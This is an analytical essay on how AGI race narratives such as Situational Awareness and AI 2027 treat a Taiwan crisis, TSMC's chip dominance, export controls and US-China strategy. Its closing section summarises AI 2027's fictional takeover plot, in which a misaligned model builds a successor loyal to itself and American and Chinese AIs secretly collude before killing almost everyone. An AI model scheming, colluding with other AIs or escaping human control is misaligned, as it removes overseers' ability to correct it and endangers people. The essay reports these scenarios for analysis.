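# Taiwan crises in published AGI race narratives, from Situational Awareness to AI 2040

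## Why Taiwan's chip factories appear in stories about a race to AGI

Several widely read scenarios and strategy papers published since 2024 describe a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many of them discuss a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. They do so mainly because Taiwan is home to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Anyone writing about which country will reach AGI first therefore has reason to consider what would happen if the island's factories stopped.

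Most of these authors see AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and many expect the transition to be short. They reason that AI research is itself cognitive work, so once AI systems can do most of it, a company can set thousands of copies of its best model to work as researchers. The copies produce a better model, which then does the research even faster. This rapid rise is called an intelligence explosion.

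In an intelligence explosion a small lead could become a large one, which explains why these narratives describe a race that somebody wins. If one country is three months ahead and automated research moves ten times as fast as human research did, its lead equals thirty months of ordinary progress. Nobody knows the real multiplier, and it may be far smaller.

### Why compute matters so much in these stories

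An AI company needs researchers, data, electricity and compute, the computing power that chips provide for training and running models. The race narratives focus on compute. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Each running copy of a finished model also needs chips, so a company with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies. During an intelligence explosion, those copies do the research, and they need more chips for their experiments.

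Compute is also hard to steal because it takes the form of buildings full of processors, whereas a trained model is a file that a spy can copy. Because the best chips come from very few factories, a government can hope to cut off a rival's supply, which would be much harder to do with ideas or mathematicians.

Some evidence counts against giving compute this much weight. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, reports a general belief that the American lead in AI is a matter of months, and thinks it has narrowed since May 2026. Chinese companies have come this close even though American rules keep the best chips from them. Better methods and distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs) can apparently make up for some missing hardware, and American critics accuse Chinese developers of distillation.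 It is unclear how far this would still apply if AI systems did the research, since the researchers themselves would then run on chips.

### What TSMC makes, and for whom

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. The four American companies all depend on TSMC. OpenAI has also chosen TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom.

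TSMC makes an AI chip's logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, in a fab (a chip factory). It uses its most advanced processes, which have labels such as "5 nanometre" and "3 nanometre" (a smaller number means a newer process). Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use a TSMC process called 4N or its variant 4NP, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation chip use 3 nanometre. TSMC then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, in a packaging step called CoWoS.

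Packaging may matter as much as the fabs, though it gets less attention. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, more than logic dies, held back AI chip production in 2025. If TSMC lost its packaging plants but kept every fab, most of the world's AI chip output would still stop until somebody replaced those plants.

TSMC's share of the foundry market, which includes chips for phones and many other products, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. The figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce and was reported by Focus Taiwan in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC is even more dominant in AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, it has the vast majority of the world's manufacturing capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres and essentially all CoWoS capacity.

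TSMC has some capacity in Arizona, and President Donald Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because AI is developing quickly and labour and water are in short supply. The dependence on Taiwan also extends well beyond TSMC, as Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there.

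If Taiwan's factories stopped production, it would cut the supply of new chips, but those already installed in data centres would keep running. One of the main disagreements among the narratives is over which country could manage better with the chips it already has.

### What export controls deny China

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has both tightened and loosened the limits on chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened them in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review applications case by case for exports to China of chips of about the class of Nvidia's H200, a strong but older model. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing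 performance", a measure that combines arithmetic speed with the number of bits per operation, is below 21,000. The bureau keeps a presumption of denial for stronger chips, so it will probably refuse those applications.

Two of the conditions bear on Taiwan. An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not use foundry capacity that American customers need. That capacity is mostly TSMC's, so American officials already treat TSMC's capacity as a scarce resource that the two countries compete for.

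Few chips now reach China by this route. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia has also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

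Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other companies' data centres. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this on November 16, 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). Sellers also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The same rule requires foreign foundries to check who really owns and controls their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This makes it harder for a Chinese firm to use a front company to have TSMC make chips it has designed.

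Hsiao reports that Chinese regulators are considering their own restriction, which would ban Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Both governments are therefore pushing Chinese AI companies to stop using Taiwanese factories, while American AI companies continue to rely on them. Much of what the narratives say about Taiwan depends on this imbalance.

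### Taiwan's status and strategic ambiguity

Taiwan has an elected government and 23.3 million people. It calls itself the Republic of China, after the state that lost the Chinese civil war to the Communist Party in 1949 and withdrew to the island. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan but has never governed it. China's leader, Xi Jinping, says he will strive for peaceful unification but will never promise to renounce force, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a background paper by the US Congressional Research Service. China's claim is decades older than the AI race, and Hsiao argues that Beijing would want the island whatever its economic value.

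The United States switched its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, it takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty and regards the island's final status as undetermined. The 1979 Taiwan Relations Act requires the United States to make defensive arms available to Taiwan and to maintain its own capacity to resist force against the island, but does not oblige it to fight. For decades most presidents have declined to say whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Its defenders argue that uncertainty about American intervention discourages Beijing from attacking and Taipei from provoking a war by declaring independence.

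Recent presidents have strained the policy in opposite directions. Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan against an invasion. Trump, after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, told Fox News that he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", and he called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a good negotiating chip with China. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress the following month that policy had not changed. The US envoy to Beijing said the same after Trump and Xi met again in September (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Jacques deLisle, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), thinks the ambiguity has become "unstrategic". A scenario writer can have Washington go to war over Taiwan or only send weapons, and either choice is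 compatible with stated policy.

### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and sabotage

Taiwan crises could affect the chip supply in very different ways. In a quarantine, China would claim the right to police traffic to the island, inspecting ships and turning some away without trying to cripple the economy. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* (2024), von Sydow's review of a decade of forecasts and scenarios, describes a quarantine as a bet that the United States would not intervene. China would stay below the threshold of open force, point to Taiwan's unclear legal status and leave the other side to decide whether to escalate.

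In a blockade, China would use military force to close sea and air access to Taiwan. Chinese military texts describe a version that includes missile strikes, naval raids and cyberattacks, which would be hard to distinguish from open war. Whether an operation counts as an act of war under international law affects how easily other countries could justify intervening. In an invasion, China would land troops and occupy the island. The scenario writers in von Sydow's review all thought an invasion less likely than a blockade.

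Chips could keep leaving Taiwan during a quarantine if inspectors let them through. Exports probably could not continue for long during a blockade, because the island imports much of its food and energy and fabs need constant electricity. Undamaged fabs could start up again once the blockade ended, though. An invasion would put the buildings, engineers and foreign suppliers at risk at the same time.

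Unlike all of these, sabotage of the fabs requires no control of the sea and no troops ashore. China could attempt it, and so could the United States or Taiwan, for instance to keep an invader from capturing working factories. Sabotage could do lasting damage to chip production without changing who governs the island.

### Where the year 2027 comes from

Writing about Taiwan often mentions the year 2027. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned of a Chinese threat to the island "in the next six years", and analysts began calling this period the Davidson window. Two years later William Burns, then director of the CIA, said American intelligence showed that Xi had told the military to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully. China has also set a military modernisation target for 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army.

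Burns was describing a readiness goal, but many people took 2027 as the date of a war. Axios, in *Taiwan 2027*, distinguishes between Xi wanting the ability to invade by that year and wanting to use it then. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), points out that the latest American assessment contradicts the common reading. In March 2026, the intelligence agencies judged that China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no fixed timeline for unification. Army Times, in *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), also cites the Pentagon's view, from late 2025, that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. The two assessments are compatible because one concerns plans and the other capability.

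AI forecasters have focused on 2027 for separate reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues chose the title *AI 2027* (2025) because of what they expected from AI. The overlap with the Chinese military's calendar is a coincidence, though a tempting one to use in a story.

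### The narratives compared

Von Sydow distinguishes forecasts from scenarios. A complete forecast states an outcome, a probability and a date, whereas a scenario describes a plausible course of events without claiming it is the likely one. Writers on AGI often mix the two. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for example, tried to describe what they thought most likely, but they wrote it as a story with two endings.

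Other authors start from a policy they want adopted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence between rival states. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote *2028* to recommend a course of action, and *AI 2040* has a similar aim. There are also shorter works, including stories of AI takeover and scenarios in which a war over Taiwan comes before AGI.

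An author's purpose affects how much readers can learn about the real risk from a Taiwan scene. If forecasters leave out a war, they presumably thought it unlikely on the path they were describing. A policy paper may include a war to show the consequences of ignoring its advice.

| Narrative | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Forecast and warning |
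| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | Policy proposal |
| Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Forecast, also meant as a warning |
| Anthropic, *2028* | 2026 | Policy proposal |
| *AI 2040* | 2026 | Policy proposal |

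## Situational Awareness: a possible war over Taiwan as AGI arrives

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the earliest of these narratives. It is a long argument with dates attached, and it treats a war over Taiwan as a danger that might coincide with the arrival of AGI, without describing how the war would start. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he published the essays in June 2024, he was starting an investment firm to bet on AGI arriving before 2030, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, so he stood to gain if markets came to share his view. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he calls the series the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade, but says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

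### Why a lead of two years would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and an American-led coalition of about the same size or smaller destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions and sensors. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country two or three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's.

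Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage from superintelligence to extend to countering nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough to gain this advantage.

Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. Friction matters because a country that designs better weapons in a data centre still has to build them. In his interview with Patel, he describes a gap between having superintelligence and having the robot factories. During that gap, the leading country's data centres would be extremely valuable, but the weapons to defend them would not yet exist.

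### A route to the frontier that bypasses TSMC

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's best models were at most as good as those of second-tier American labs. But he thought China could catch up once its government took AGI seriously, partly because it could make its own chips. The Chinese foundry SMIC could manufacture at 7 nanometres, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made this way, cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100. He estimated that China was paying two to three times as much as Nvidia's customers for the same performance.

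*Situational Awareness* argues that China could afford much higher chip manufacturing costs, because they make up little of the cost of a data centre. It estimates that making the logic die accounts for under 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that memory and packaging bring the total to under 20%. Chips account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing costs are therefore at most 12% of the total, and tripling them would raise the total by less than a quarter. It also claims that even a tenfold increase would not hugely raise the cost of China's data centres. This is true if only the logic die becomes more expensive, but if memory and packaging also cost ten times as much, the total could double.

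For China, making enough chips is a harder problem than keeping their price down. Aschenbrenner calls it a critical open question how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and he notes that Chinese chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory when he wrote. But he sees a very reasonable chance of China producing chips on a large scale within a few years.

Situational Awareness expects electricity to be scarcer than chips for the biggest data centres, which would favour China. A trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. In the decade before the essay was published, China built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

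Aschenbrenner thought China was most likely to stay competitive through theft. In *Lock Down the Labs* he distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the algorithmic secrets needed to build one. He thought the secrets could be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because China could use the copy to start its own explosion, however far behind it had been.

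China would not need TSMC for any of this, because it would make its chips at SMIC, power them from its own grid and copy the software from California. American companies would still buy from Taiwan, so a halt in Taiwanese production would reduce the American supply of new chips more than the Chinese supply. Aschenbrenner does not draw this conclusion, although his forecasts support it. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he estimates that AI chips will use the equivalent of a quarter of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output by about 2026, all of it by 2028 and four times as much by 2030. The intelligence explosion he predicts depends on TSMC expanding without interruption through the years he considers most dangerous.

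Theft also affects Beijing's motives. A government that can copy American models has less reason to fight over the factories that make the chips they run on. Aschenbrenner wants Washington to put the labs under military-grade security. He does not discuss the trade-off that, if this worked, China would lose its easiest way of keeping up and might find an attack on the chip supply more attractive.

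### The passages on Taiwan

Aschenbrenner mentions Taiwan only briefly in his chapters on industry and China, and not at all in those on security and the government project. In the industry chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he describes American subsidies for domestic fabs as insurance against "the Taiwan contingency". In the China chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that China is probably already stealing Nvidia's designs from the Taiwanese supply chain. Among other things, he also accuses the Chinese regime there of aiming to crush a free neighbouring nation, evidently Taiwan.

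The main passage on Taiwan comes at the end of the China chapter in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that the race to AGI is adding to an already unstable world, with wars in Eastern Europe and the Middle East and a Chinese Communist Party that regards taking Taiwan as its destiny. He sees an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI in about 2027 and forecasts of when China would be ready to invade, and he expects this convergence to grow stronger as the world starts to take AGI seriously. He compares the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium deposits had been in Berlin in 1960. He thinks there is "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war.

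West Berlin in 1960 was an enclave inside communist East Germany. Aschenbrenner told Patel that Eisenhower and Kennedy both threatened nuclear war several times to protect it. Uranium there would have given the two sides a material reason to fight over a city that was already dangerous for political reasons, and the comparison suits Taiwan well in this respect. It is a weaker guide to how an attacker would behave, because anyone who wants uranium has to hold the ground it lies in, while a country that only wants to deprive a rival of chips can destroy the fabs from a distance.

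Aschenbrenner uses the uranium comparison again in the chapter on industry, where it makes foreign fabs sound much less alarming. He writes that making chips abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting AGI data centres abroad is like building and storing the bombs there. He would therefore prioritise data centres on American soil and rely more on Japan and South Korea for new fabs, since building fabs in the United States had proved slow and expensive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats dependence on foreign chips as a more urgent problem. It warns that a national project using the existing supply chain, including chips made and packaged in Taiwan, could end up with Chinese sabotage built into its data centres, and that moving production home would take years.

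Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China would not just invade Taiwan, given that the United States was on course to win and needed chips made on the island. Aschenbrenner first talked about data centres, which he thought the United States would probably have to protect by threatening nuclear retaliation. He thought China might still attack them in ways nobody could trace. On Taiwan, he cited the "terrible twenties", the late 2020s, when China's military modernisation would coincide with a low point in American naval capacity. He said an invasion looked appealing, though perhaps less so if someone could disable the chipmaking machines remotely. The ability to disable them would not deter China if it invaded to put the fabs out of action rather than to use them.

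In a footnote, *Situational Awareness* describes a limited window before the leading country pulls irreversibly ahead, when its rivals will have a big incentive to disable its superintelligence data centres in a first strike. It does not compare these data centres with TSMC's fabs as targets. Destroying the fabs during that window would not remove the chips already in the data centres. It would do more damage some years earlier, while the leader was still building them.

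These passages suggest that China would attack Taiwan in 2027 or the few years after. Its motive would mainly be its old claim to the island, which chips and AGI make more dangerous. Aschenbrenner discusses an invasion but never considers a blockade. He says only that "all bets are off", without explaining what would trigger the invasion, whether the United States would fight, whether the fabs would survive or what would happen to the American AGI effort. He comes closest to describing an outcome when he tells Patel that the United States might win a short war or defend Taiwan. In a longer war, he thought China might mobilise its industry better, since it builds roughly 200 times as many ships.

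### The Project and the offer to China

Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thinks this is the only safe course. In *The Project*, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

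Situational Awareness proposes that an inner circle of allies develop superintelligence together, as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to do with the atomic bomb. The circle would include Britain, other NATO members, and Japan and South Korea for their role in the chip supply chain. The list leaves out Taiwan. A wider group of countries, including some dictatorships, would receive the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

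Situational Awareness proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the AGI race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on proliferation and rules on safety. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner added an agreed ratio of compute between the two countries to these terms.

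Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because the gains from cheating would be too large. The nuclear powers could cut their arsenals from roughly 60,000 warheads to 10,000 because an extra 10,000 on one side would have made little difference, but in a world with no warheads, a single secret bomb would give its owner a decisive advantage. He thinks AGI is like the second case, since a government that broke the agreement and gained three months might win outright. He therefore wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, which would also give it time to slow down and check that its systems were safe.

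It is unclear whether the offer of non-interference covers Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as an internal matter, so a promise not to interfere might mean abandoning it. If Washington excluded Taiwan from the promise, the two countries' most dangerous dispute would remain.

### Whether the race would provoke the war

If the Chinese government believed Aschenbrenner's argument, it would have a reason to attack Taiwan. If superintelligence brings complete dominance, the country in second place has to act before the leader builds it, and Taiwan's chip fabs are an exposed target. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* makes this case against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC out of action, which missiles could do without an invasion. *TSMC Risk* proposes selling Nvidia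 chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC, so that Beijing would also lose from an attack.

Aschenbrenner would presumably object that this remedy gives China more compute and makes the race closer. It also works only if Beijing values its supply of chips more than it fears American superintelligence. If he is right about how decisive superintelligence would be, Beijing might well sacrifice the chips.

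Aschenbrenner did anticipate part of the problem. His offer is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, and he hopes that a large enough lead will convince Beijing that a deal is its best option. But before the lead gets that large, China can see it growing and can still do something about it. Beijing would also have to trust a rival that might soon be able to break its promises without consequences. When Patel asked about credibility, Aschenbrenner replied that AI systems would help with enforcement. This answer is weak because the best systems would by then be American.

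Other critics think Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the study of securitisation, in which people present an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional measures. It likens his account to the most dangerous examples of securitisation because he puts national security so far ahead of other concerns. It also faults him for neglecting the option of a pause and being too pessimistic about cooperation. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Tegmark (2024) called this a "suicide race" and a threat to American security.

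Aschenbrenner told Patel that most of what he had written was a prediction, and that cooperation would be better in an ideal world. He said that publishing involved a tough trade-off because it risked alerting China to AGI, but he thought the subject was already in the open and hoped more people would read the essays in the West than in China. He admitted that he had little sense of how Chinese elites think and was very uncertain how seriously China took AGI. This is a large gap, because his scenario requires Beijing to come to see AGI much as he does.

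The secure lead may also be unattainable. RAND, an American research institute, says algorithmic insights are much harder to contain than model weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. If they leak, China stays close and the United States never reaches the point at which it would make the offer. It would then be in the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

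### His forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up better than his political ones. Soon after *Situational Awareness* was published, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open but looks much less rash now. In May, Dubach (2026) found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track.

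In Washington, by contrast, little has gone as Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, and the government had loosened export controls. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* had accepted his premises about compute and military power but denied that a government takeover would follow, and so far it has been right. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines, however, run to 2028 or later.

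Aschenbrenner was right that China would remain competitive. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but their lead is now generally believed to be months. He also expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall well behind. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) counts that forecast about open models as his one clear error and says its implications for his geopolitical argument are underappreciated. China can download these models without stealing anything, so tighter security at American labs would protect less of their lead than he supposed.

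Chips have turned out to be scarcer than Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*. He expected packaging and memory to be tight at first but thought power would be the larger constraint overall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the biggest American cloud companies would build more data centres if they could get the chips, and that TSMC's 3-nanometre process is among the tightest bottlenecks. This makes Taiwan more important to the race than he suggested, and China's speed at building power stations somewhat less important.

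The expected dates of an invasion and of AGI also match less closely now, since American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China does not plan to invade in 2027. But Aschenbrenner's timetable puts the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029, so the period he feared most has not yet begun.

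## AI 2027 and other takeover stories: an attack on Taiwan is discussed but not carried out

Aschenbrenner left open how a war over Taiwan would begin. Ten months after his essays, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated the race month by month in *AI 2027*, so they had to decide whether China would attack. In the story, Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion in 2026, hawks press for action in 2027, and the United States and China both move forces around the island. Nobody attacks Taiwan in either ending.

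AI 2027 gives Taiwan only a few sentences because its main subject is AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and end up running the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher like Aschenbrenner, wrote it with co-authors including Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the material to make it more engaging. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times.

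According to its web edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies or AI systems in an imagined crisis. The team explained in a November 2025 note that they had thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Mid-2026: a blockade or an invasion as an answer to scarce chips

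AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, mainly because it doesn't have enough hardware. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and the chips it makes itself are about three years behind the ones American companies get from Taiwan.

Kokotajlo and colleagues break this down in a footnote, using H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. China has 3 million, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it has added:

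- 800,000 come from 2 million Huawei 910C chips.
- 450,000 come from about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s.
- 250,000 come from about a million weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, that China has imported legally.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so on these figures nearly half of China's new compute comes from Taiwan. A blockade that stopped the fabs would also cut off China's supply of those chips.

China's leader, called the General Secretary in AI 2027, has until now preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalise AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone, a huge data centre with secure housing for researchers, at the Tianwan nuclear power station. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there. Other Party members discuss extreme ways to cancel out the West's advantage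 in chips, including a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion. AI 2027 covers this discussion in three short sentences and does not report how it ends.

The story turns instead to espionage. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal.

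A stolen model would let China make better use of the compute it had but would not give it more chips, so the shortage that led Party members to consider action against Taiwan would remain.

### February 2027: forces move after a theft

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by early 2027. The model triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms, and China decides to steal it. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4% of the file from each, and finish in under two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

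The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI compute is now in the zone at Tianwan, which has no connection to outside networks. Both governments then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. AI 2027 mentions no ultimatum or specific threat and never says what becomes of these forces.

The two governments are quarrelling over a stolen file, and chips play no direct part in the confrontation. But their forces already face each other around Taiwan, where a collision between ships or aircraft could start a war that neither side had planned, even if both thought the fabs were worth more intact. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explore this possibility, which seems at least as plausible as a deliberate attack on TSMC.

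They do allow for a Taiwan crisis with other causes. In the same scene, AI rises from fifth to second on the US administration's list of priorities. A footnote suggests that the top item might be an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home.

The zone at Tianwan now holds 2 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 5 million in all of China. OpenBrain still has twice as much compute as DeepCent. China's chips are also lower quality on average and harder to connect to each other, but the stolen Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers fix much of this within about a month.

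### August 2027: the hawks point to TSMC

In August 2027 the White House realizes that an intelligence explosion is under way. OpenBrain's AI systems are improving algorithms 25 times as fast as human researchers would alone, while DeepCent's are doing so 10 times as fast. China is two months behind and has 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together.

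China has far more chips than before, but its share of the world total has fallen. The Tianwan zone now has 5 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of the national total, which implies about 8.3 million nationally. That is nearly three times China's total in mid-2026, but the world total has more than tripled, from about 25 million to about 83 million. These numbers are rough, and AI 2027 does not keep them entirely consistent. A footnote to the next scene gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world has on the August figures.

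The American government responds to its narrow lead by tightening export controls on chips. It orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees. The wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy. In case China catches up, the government also draws up a plan to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. The plan would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on data centres in China as a last resort.

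Chinese officials discuss their own options with more urgency. Doves propose another attempt to steal OpenBrain's weights, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, because TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. AI 2027 then moves on to OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, and leaves the hawks' proposal unresolved.

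The hawks make their case just after China has lost its last spy, which illustrates the trade-off in Aschenbrenner's call for tighter security. In the story, American officials tighten security and export controls to protect their lead, but both steps make an attack on Taiwan more attractive to Beijing. Export controls do so because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy or smuggle, the less it loses if TSMC stops making them.

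| Date in the story | China's AI compute | American position | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million H100-equivalents, 12% of the world total | OpenBrain about six months ahead | Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion |
| February 2027 | About 5 million | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute | Both sides move forces around the island |
| August 2027 | About 8.3 million, 10% | American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20% | Hawks urge action because of TSMC |
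| December 2027, slowdown ending only | DeepCent has about 10% | OpenBrain has 50% | China considers war and is already preparing to invade |

The totals for February and August follow from what Kokotajlo and colleagues report about the zone at Tianwan.

### The race ending: Taiwan disappears from the story

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The story splits in October, when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is still two months behind. The committee hears that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or quickly negotiated a treaty.

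In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to people. In November, DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary realises that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government easily. Chinese researchers have also convinced him that misaligned AI is a real danger, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when he is winning, and the race continues.

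The race ending does not mention Taiwan. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and during 2028 American and Chinese AI systems persuade their countries' militaries to build new weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace these systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. The agreement is secretly a bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, which are both misaligned. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, presumably including the people of Taiwan. AI 2027 does not say who governs the island by then.

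China's restraint in November 2027 is hard to explain. Its leader fears for his regime, the United States has rejected his best offer, and his position is getting worse. He therefore has the motive for a preventive attack, made before China grows weaker. In a summary of the scenario's lessons, AI Futures Project expects the race to superintelligence to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and adds that a country without a deal may prefer war to surrender. In the race ending, China goes more than a year without a deal after its offer fails, but it neither fights nor surrenders during that time.

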